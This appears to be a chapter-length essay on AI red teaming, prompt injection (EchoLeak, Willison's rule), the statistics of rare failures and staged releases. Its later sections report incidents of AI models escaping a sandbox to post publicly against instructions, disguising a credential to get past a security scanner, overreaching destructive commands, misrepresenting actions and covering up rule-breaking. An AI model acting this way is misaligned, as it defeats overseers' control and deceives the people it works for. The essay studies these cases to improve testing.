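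Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 descriptions and tested newer models. Grok 4 often took a surprising action that nobody had requested and then misrepresented it when questioned, and it did this more often than any other model tested. Separate scores for initiative and deception would not show whether both happened in the same conversation, so someone had to read the conversations to see the connection.

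Petri still needs human imagination. Anthropic found that current models were not very good at inventing strategies from scratch, and that the tool worked best with specific instructions. It can therefore explore many variations on a combination that somebody has suggested, but may not come up with an unfamiliar one. Its scores also depend on which situations the researchers chose to include, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a model would misbehave in real use.

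Another difficulty is that models can recognise a test. For the new version, Anthropic rewrote its descriptions and added a filter that makes the auditor revise unrealistic messages. Together, these changes led to a median 47.3% reduction in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. But the changes also hid opportunities to misbehave among more ordinary material, and some models missed them. A lower score could therefore mean that a model behaved better or that it never noticed the chance to behave badly. Testers can distinguish the two by checking whether the model read the relevant file or message.

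Developers can also use automated attackers to compare different ways of attacking a product. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol, including tests with GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red teamer. The model failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks in chat. When agents processed outside content with hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. Other differences between the two sets of attacks may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer who tested only the chat window would have greatly underestimated the agent's vulnerability.

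### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses. It can bring in people with skills the developer's own testers lack, and can continue after release. But its rules influence what participants look for. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI invited selected researchers to find a single strategy that would get past its biological safeguards at every step of a series. A researcher who needed a different strategy for each step would not qualify, even if they obtained the same dangerous information.

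Companies may also refuse to pay for flaws they already know about. Willison describes how the researcher Ayush Paul got around a restriction on Claude's web tool and obtained a user's name, city and employer. Anthropic did not pay him, saying it had already identified the problem, and has since fixed it. Google also excluded some data-theft attacks on its Antigravity coding tool as known issues. Such rules avoid paying twice for the same discovery, but they could discourage people from reporting that a known flaw becomes much worse when combined with something else.

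### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT agent's red teamers knew which harms they were looking for. In April 2025, however, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that caused a harm its testing did not measure. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Later the same week, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an early assessment that several changes in the update may have combined to make the model sycophantic. These included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

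In the feedback change, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely during training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how safe-looking changes can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer loses 5 points under the main signal, and each of three changes gives flattery 2 points. Flattery loses 3 points overall with one change and 1 point with two, but it gains 1 point with all three, so training starts to encourage it. Someone who tested the changes one at a time or in pairs would see no flattery and might approve them all.

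The combination of changes is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation, because OpenAI has not published a comparison of versions with and without each change. OpenAI tested the combined update before release, as it normally tries small changes separately, then combines them in one model and evaluates it. That evaluation was not enough because it did not measure sycophancy.

The offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. This was weak evidence against sycophancy, since people may well like a model that flatters them. Thumbs-up ratings were used in both training and the test, so the test could favor the same mistake that training had introduced.

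OpenAI's expert testers spend time talking to each new model and judging how it behaves, and several felt that this one was "slightly off". Their concerns were mostly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. People soon complained and shared examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT provided. This was in effect red teaming, and a tester could have made the same request before release. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's instructions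 that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions.

### EchoLeak

A test of the model's answers alone could have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update, but EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, arose from what the model could access. Copilot works with a company's emails, documents and chats. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot could then pass on private data without the employee clicking on anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Willison, 2025) identifies the flaw as another case of one system combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

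In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) reports that the security start-up Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned and found a flaw in it in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found related problems in May. Aim Security waited for a complete fix before publishing its research on 11 June. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers had been affected.

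SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* notes that the attack got past several defences, including a filter for hostile instructions and measures to stop data from leaving. Testing such defences separately can make a product look safer than it is. If three defences each stop 95% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only one attack in 8,000 gets past all three. But an attacker can keep revising a single message until it gets past all three, and then the failures are no longer independent.

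### Willison's rule as a check on a design

Aim Security needed months to build a working attack, but a designer could have recognised the dangerous combination much sooner. Willison's rule is that no agent should have all three of these permissions at once: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and the ability to send information out. To apply it, the designer lists everything the agent can use and marks which of the three each item provides. If the tools that can be on in the same session together provide all three, she removes one of those permissions.

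Most mistakes are likely to come from filling in the columns. An email tool brings in untrusted text as well as private data, because anyone can send the user a message. Willison points out that an agent can send information out by loading an image or by giving the user a link to click. Limiting the agent to approved websites doesn't necessarily prevent leaks, since one of those sites may let an attacker collect data. The designer should also repeat the check whenever a user can add a new tool.

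Willison considers the outward channel the easiest of the three to remove, because the agent can still read the user's files and the web without it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, takes this approach by restricting outgoing network requests with fixed rules that do not depend on an AI model's judgement. Hostile text can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong in this mode.

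The rule flags many products that people find useful. ChatGPT agent had all three permissions at launch if a user connected a private account, and OpenAI relied on training, filters and confirmations to keep it safe. Lockdown Mode is optional because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Some developers hope that better safeguards will make the restriction unnecessary. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 attack scenarios against its Claude Code programming tool, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against the three newest models tested. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and the result only puts an upper limit on how often similar attacks could succeed.

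A design that passes the check may still be unsafe in other ways. An agent with no outward channel can delete the wrong files, and the rule would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery. The check is a quick way to find one serious compound risk, so the red team can spend its time on combinations that no rule covers.

### Signs of weak red teaming

A short testing window is one warning sign. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They may also have to share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Testers may still find individual weaknesses in a few days, but they have less time to combine them. By contrast, AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards ran from May to August 2025, and the two organisations repeatedly fixed and retested the system.

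Long tests can also become too expensive for outside testers, who rely on companies to give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies. This could make testers reluctant to press for more time or publish an embarrassing result.

Missing or broken tools can make a product look safer than it is. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. OpenAI reports that the agent's scores on two sets of biology questions then fell below those of o3. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that combining the tools had made the model less capable. Red teamers should record which tools the agent used in each session, and repeat the session if the tools were not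 working or the developer has changed the product.

The GPT-4o case illustrates what can happen when a developer releases a model on the strength of good average results despite testers' doubts. A vague doubt is a good reason to run another test, even if it is a poor reason to cancel a release. OpenAI's testers could have written 50 messages in which a user proposes a bad plan, sent them to the old and new versions, and counted how often each version praised the plan. If the new version did so far more often, OpenAI would have had a measured result to weigh against the favourable ratings from its user trial.

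## Calculating what a limited number of tests can exclude

None of the 720 attacks in the Claude Code test that Anthropic commissioned succeeded. Even if attacks worked once in 1,000 attempts on average, there would be about an even chance that none of the 720 would succeed. A developer can calculate how high the failure rate could still be when every test passes, and how many tests it needs to find a rare interaction.

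### The rule of three

If a harm occurs in a proportion *p* of uses and testers carry out *n* independent runs, each run is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* runs are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Butler and Finelli use the same reasoning in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to calculate the probability of at least one software failure, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

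To find the upper limit, testers ask what value of *p* would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound. For 720 independent attempts, the bound is 1 in 240.

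| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Events this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The bound is not an estimate of the rate. After 3,000 runs without the harm, it may be impossible, or it may occur 10,000 times in the next ten million uses.

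If the testers see one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two failures it becomes 6.3. They can't return to 3 by fixing the fault and ignoring the failed run, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. In practice, they start counting test runs again after the fix. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the only way to become confident in a fix seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

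Testing many combinations also weakens the conclusion. A team that tests all 45 pairs of ten components gets 45 bounds, each with up to a 5% chance of being too low. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the team must replace the 3 with 6.8.

Running this many tests is expensive when the tasks are long. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Zero Energy range cost $168, so 3,000 runs at that price would cost about half a million dollars.

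### Searching for a rare condition

Suppose a condition occurs in 1 of 10,000 uses and causes harm in 1 of 5 of those. Harm then occurs in 1 of 50,000 uses. Ten million uses would include about 1,000 with the condition, and about 200 of those would cause harm. A team that tested 3,000 randomly chosen uses would have a 94% chance of seeing no harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing harm at least once, it would need to test about 150,000 uses.

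If the testers know the condition, they can create it in every run. Each run then has an 80% chance of showing no harm. The chance that every run shows no harm is 5.5% after 13 runs and 4.4% after 14, so 14 runs are enough. Creating the condition reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of about 10,000, because it otherwise occurs in about one run in 10,000.

Compound risks can easily be this rare. Two features that each appear in 1% of tasks will appear together in 1 of 10,000 tasks if they are unrelated. A tester who suspects only one of the two can still greatly reduce the number of runs needed by including it in every run. Both features then appear together in 1 of 100 runs, the harm occurs in 1 of 500, and about 1,500 runs are enough.

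Testers also don't need to know which combination is dangerous if it is on a short list. With ten components, they could switch on each of the 45 pairs 14 times, which takes 630 runs. The six-run covering array described earlier switches on every pair at least once, so repeating it 14 times would test each pair at least 14 times in only 84 runs. This shortcut works only if the harm still occurs 1 time in 5 regardless of what the other eight components are doing.

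A clean result also rules out more when testers force the condition. If 3,000 forced runs produce no harm, the harm rate when the condition is present is probably below 1 in 1,000. Since the condition occurs in only 1 of 10,000 uses, it should cause at most about one harmful event in ten million uses. With 3,000 harmless random runs, that limit would be about 10,000 events. But the forced runs cover only that condition, and the conclusion depends on the condition staying rare, whereas an attacker who can create it at will faces the odds of 1 in 5.

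Targeted tests don't help if nobody has listed the dangerous combination of capabilities. Finding it then requires more runs on a wider variety of tasks. Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each run so that they need fewer.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries in a sample

An ordinary test records whether one answer to a query was harmful. Because a model's answers vary, such a test can miss a query that produces a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. They used the highest probabilities in a small sample of queries to predict the highest in a much larger set.

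The forecasting method converts each query's probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and keeps the ten highest. It plots each of these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, gives reason to expect these points to lie close to a straight line, so extending the line gives a forecast for queries too rare to appear in the sample.

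Suppose, as a made-up example, that the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If this pattern continues, it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest query in 10,000 has a 1 in 100 chance and the riskiest in 100,000 has a 1 in 10 chance. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

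For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of far more than ten.

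Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes less work than sampling and grading whole answers. In a smaller experiment with whole answers, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts. They tested extrapolation up to about 1,000 times the sample size. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but have not checked it on the billions of queries that a popular product receives.

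The forecast also assumes that later queries resemble the sample, which is a serious limitation for compound risks. In the rare-condition example, a sample of 1,000 queries has only about a 10% chance of including the condition. If the sample doesn't include it, the line drawn through the ten highest scores may not predict a jump to 1 in 5.

Two newer methods make rare failures more common during testing, then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one, which samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights them by how likely the original model was to give them. This can estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary runs with no failures give an upper bound of only 1 in 167. But the method estimates the risk for a given query, so someone still has to supply the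 query that contains the dangerous condition.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search in stages for prompts that cause a rare failure. Suppose they keep the worst 10% of prompts at each stage and generate similar ones. After three stages, the prompts represent the worst 1 in 1,000. If a fifth of those cause the failure, the estimated rate is 1 in 5,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results do not estimate rates in real use.

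### Replaying real conversations

Developers can get more realistic prompts from users' conversations with an earlier model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this. They remove identifying details from a conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way to see whether the results before release predicted its behaviour.

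They froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The table gives some of the forecasts, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
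| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 21 times too low, and it predicted a decrease when the behaviour in fact became more common. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, they estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

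Across three releases, replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in disallowed content, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted 7. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. Replay was closer to the actual rate in 11 of all 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. Replay is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the previous one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

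Replayed conversations also look less like tests. A detector classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 99% of traditional tests.

The method can still miss rare misbehaviour. From about 700,000 conversations, the researchers calculated that they could expect to catch a new kind only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, or about 1 in 35,000. This threshold is higher than the 1 in 233,000 given by the rule of three because they assumed that a new pattern might go unrecognised until it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new patterns. The harm in the rare-condition example, at 1 in 50,000, would have about an 11% chance of appearing fewer than ten times in a sample this size.

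Some compound risks would not appear in the replay. The main study left out conversations that included attached files, came from business accounts, or took place in products that other companies had built on the models. These conversations often combine private data with tools. Old conversations also can't show how people will use a tool that didn't exist at the time.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and websites, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The imitating model had access to the original trajectory, the code and records of past tool calls. When a model was asked to pick out the real trajectory, it chose the wrong one 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing.

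OpenAI has since used replay for GPT-6 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model produced about half as many warnings of severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A failure that never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks could still occur in 1 of 18,000.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have roughly a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

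They calculated that an observer who knows only that a program has run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing should put the chance of it running for a further time *t* without failing at *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. An even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years. For an AI system with 3,000 clean runs, the formula gives only a 0.03% chance that the next ten million uses will all be clean, though it assumes that the harm can occur.

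Running many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculate that the first failure would take over a million years on average with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. AI developers can run thousands of copies more easily than aircraft makers can, but they still have to pay for the runs and grade the results.

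Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the rest take longer to find. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini examined, almost twelve times as much total testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. Other evidence, such as a development method's record, also adds less than people might hope. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next will succeed.

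A developer might try to avoid long tests by measuring safeguards separately and multiplying their failure rates. Suppose two safeguards each fail in 1 of 1,000 cases. If they fail independently, both will fail in 1 of a million. Testing the pair together 3,000 times without a joint failure shows only that joint failures are probably rarer than 1 in 1,000, which already follows from the separate rates. Confirming a rate of 1 in a million would take three million tests without a joint failure.

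The assumption of independence has also failed in experiments. Butler and Finelli describe one in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and researchers ran them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same could happen when one language model checks another.

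One response is to design the surrounding system so that it does not need such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection has to come from separate safety mechanisms.

### How the calculations go wrong

The rule of three applies to independent runs, but repeated runs are often not independent. The 720 attempts against Claude Code used 72 attack scenarios. If the outcome depended entirely on the scenario, the repeats would add no information, and the bound would rise from 1 in 240 to about 1 in 24. Repeating a prompt shows random variation in the answers, but testers need different prompts to learn about rare conditions.

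The bound also applies only to the mix of uses that the testers sampled. If a new feature makes the condition in the earlier example occur in 1 of 100 uses instead of 1 of 10,000, the number of harmful events in ten million uses rises from 200 to 20,000, even though the model hasn't changed. Such shifts are common. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation.

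A model that recognises tests creates a similar problem. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. If a model recognises 2,900 of 3,000 runs as tests and behaves better because of it, only the other 100 provide much evidence about its behaviour in real use, and they give a bound of 3%.

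A run counts as clean only because a grader found nothing wrong with it. If the grader catches half of all failures, the bound doubles, so 3,000 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 500. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, the runs put no bound on how often that kind occurs. Testers can check a grader by giving it trajectories with known failures, but the rule of three applies here too, so a grader that catches all 30 planted failures could still miss nearly 1 in 10.

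False alarms also matter when failures are rare. In the 150,000 random runs of the earlier example, a grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless run in 1,000 would raise about 150 false alarms, compared with three real failures. Someone would have to read all the flagged runs carefully enough to find the three.

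## Releasing to a few users first

In a limited release, the developer monitors a small group of users before giving more people access to a system. These users bring their own files, accounts and habits, so they may create combinations missing from both testers' lists and replayed conversations. They can also be harmed or cause harm. The developer should therefore plan the release as an experiment and decide beforehand who takes part, what the system may do, what to record, what would stop the trial and what result would justify wider access.

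### Designing the trial

The choice of users determines which combinations of capabilities can occur. Employees are easy to watch and quick to report odd behaviour, but most of them do a technology company's work. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a trial that began in August 2025 with 1,000 paying subscribers, who tested a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic asked for people whose computers were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. This protected the participants but also excluded some of the settings where a mistake would do the most damage.

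Anthropic limited the extension's permissions too. It blocked some kinds of website, including financial services, and by default Claude asked the user before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. A developer that later lifts such limits should avoid admitting many new users at the same time, because it could not then tell which change caused a new problem. It could instead run the factorial comparison described earlier in real use, by giving the new permission to a randomly chosen half of the existing users and comparing the two halves.

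The developer needs to record whole trajectories, along with the tools, permissions and safeguards that were active in each session. Otherwise, it cannot count how often a dangerous combination was present. It also needs to decide which events will stop the trial and who has the authority to stop it. That person can act only after someone notices a problem, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face until a week after it happened.

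### How much a small trial can reveal

Suppose 200 users each run 30 sessions a day for 20 days, for a total of 120,000 sessions. If no harmful events occur, the rule of three puts their rate below about 1 in 40,000, assuming reviewers would notice every event. If reviewers took a week to notice a problem, users would run another 42,000 sessions in that time.

For a compound risk, often a small fraction of the 120,000 sessions are relevant. If 2% of them combine private files, strangers' text and an outward channel, the theft Willison described could happen in only 2,400 sessions. If none of those sessions shows a theft, the rate among such sessions could still be as high as about 1 in 800. If the danger depends on something about the user, such as her company's unusual mail system, the sample is 200 people, however many sessions they run. If 1 person in 200 has such a setup, there is about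 a 37% chance that nobody in the trial has it.

Small trials are also better at revealing accidents than attacks. The participants are usually trustworthy, and few attackers will target a product that has only a few hundred users. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 includes a visit to a hostile web page, and such pages succeed 11.2% of the time. The 120,000 sessions would include about 12 such visits, with a 24% chance that none of the attacks succeeded. So the developer still needs red teamers to carry out attacks.

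The size of the trial also limits how much larger the next one can safely be. If a clean trial is followed by one ten times as large, a rate of 1 in 40,000 would mean about 30 harmful events. That may be acceptable if the harm is a deleted draft, but not if even one event would be intolerable.

### OpenAI's model for long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the clearest published case of a limited release revealing such failures. The model was a general-purpose one that can work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes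 looked for a way to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

In one incident, the model found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox, got past the restrictions on outside access and posted its work publicly.

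This has the form of a compound risk. The conflicting instructions and the flawed sandbox could also have caused trouble with earlier models, but those models failed to find a flaw and gave up on posting. The missing component was the newer model's persistence, which is useful in mathematics.

In another incident, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to retrieve them. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI presents this as a sequence of steps that can each look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome. That is true of the steps that handled pieces of text, but less true of the plan to take private solutions. The model also wrote, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that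 it was getting round the scanner, so anyone reading the whole trajectory could easily have seen what was wrong.

OpenAI paused internal access and turned the incidents into new adversarial evaluations. It also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to retain them better. A new monitor reviews the trajectory as it grows, and can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

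OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

The replay is weaker evidence than a fresh trial. It used situations that had already gone wrong, so it could show that the safeguards work on known failures but not that they work on new ones. The model did not always repeat its earlier actions, partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. The severity ratings are also debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. A rating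 based on what the model attempted might have been higher.

OpenAI does not give the number of users, sessions or incidents, so outsiders cannot calculate how often serious circumvention could still happen. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports more precise results from a later test of an expanded monitoring system on records of the Hugging Face attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

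The "limited" use also affected people outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, and Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, built on the idea and credited the post. This doesn't seem to have harmed anyone, but if the post had contained a password or a dangerous method, closing it would have come too late. A system with few users can still affect many people, especially if it can find a way onto the internet.

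### Could longer tests have found these failures?

A test could probably have revealed the behaviour behind the GitHub post. Testers could give the model two conflicting instructions, block the forbidden route with a barrier that has a hidden flaw, and leave the model running for several hours. The incident in fact happened during a long internal evaluation, which revealed the behaviour, but in a sandbox that could not contain it. Testers could have found the forgotten instructions even more directly by giving the model a rule at the start and checking hours later whether it still followed it.

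The disguised credential is harder to test for in advance. Someone would have to think of combining, in one test, private solutions the model can reach, a credential that unlocks them and a scanner the model has to get past. OpenAI could build such tests afterwards because it had already seen what the model did.

Before opening Claude Mythos Preview to wide internal use, Anthropic let only a small group use it for 24 hours and kept it away from its internal coding agents, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Staff ran about a dozen sets of tests, including a replay of a week of real internal coding requests. They found no evidence that the model had consistent harmful goals of its own, and Anthropic widened access on 24 February.

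The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, the model published internal technical material on GitHub against the user's wishes, much as OpenAI's model had published its contest entry. In another, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, but it ended all users' similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful.

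Anthropic says time was only part of the problem. Its automated auditor had trouble imitating very long sessions, and a group small enough to be safe could not cover the variety of settings in which the model was later used. Many of the worst behaviours were also rare. Monitoring found clear cases of the model covering up its own rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. Even at a rate of one in a million, the 200-user trial would have had only about an 11% chance of including a case.

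Anthropic had seen loosely similar rule-breaking during training, but it could not tell how this would carry over to real use. Such a warning gives a developer reason to design a specific test before letting staff use the model, even if the developer cannot yet tell how serious the problem is.

Both companies have since put more emphasis on testing before internal use. Anthropic plans to repeat its 24-hour check with more tests in the software its agents actually use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes adding longer interactions to the company's fixed tests as work in progress.

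annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum of 10 days between registering a version of a model with an auditor and using it internally for anything but safety tests. The minimum might later rise to 90 days. A longer wait would help with tasks that themselves last for days. Running a thousand copies for 24 hours produces many trajectories, but none longer than a day. For failures that take an hour to develop, such as the GitHub post, more copies and more varied tasks would help at least as much as more days.

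### Deciding when to widen access

Anthropic set a more explicit condition for expanding its Chrome extension trial than OpenAI did for its long-task model. Before the trial, Anthropic tested the extension on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. When Claude acted without the usual confirmations, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added new safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to consider more kinds of attack and bring these percentages "much closer to zero" before releasing the extension more widely.

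| | OpenAI's long-task model | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude for Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First users | Limited internal use | A small test group, then staff generally | 1,000 subscribers |
| Published results | Examples, no rates | Upper limits on the rates of several behaviours | Attack success with and without new safeguards |
| Condition for the next step | New safeguards pass a replay test | Leadership reviews the results of a 24-hour check | Attack success "much closer to zero" |

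The Chrome condition specifies a measurement and the direction it has to move, so outsiders can hold Anthropic to it, but it doesn't specify how close to zero the measurement must get. Willison considers 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate and doubts that such a product would be a good idea without complete protection. Checking even a much stricter standard would take more tests than Anthropic ran. If none of the 123 test cases had fooled Claude, and the cases were independent, the true success rate of attacks could still have been 2.4%.

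The conditions for some later releases are harder to check. According to Fortune, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's first users access and promised to admit more once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers on 5 November 2026, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that all approved customers of the same programme would follow "over the coming weeks". That is a timetable with no stated result that would change it. OpenAI set a firmer condition for its own research in August, when it kept many workloads paused until they had moved to environments that met a new security standard. Someone can check whether a workload has moved, although this condition concerns the safeguards around a model and not how the model behaves.

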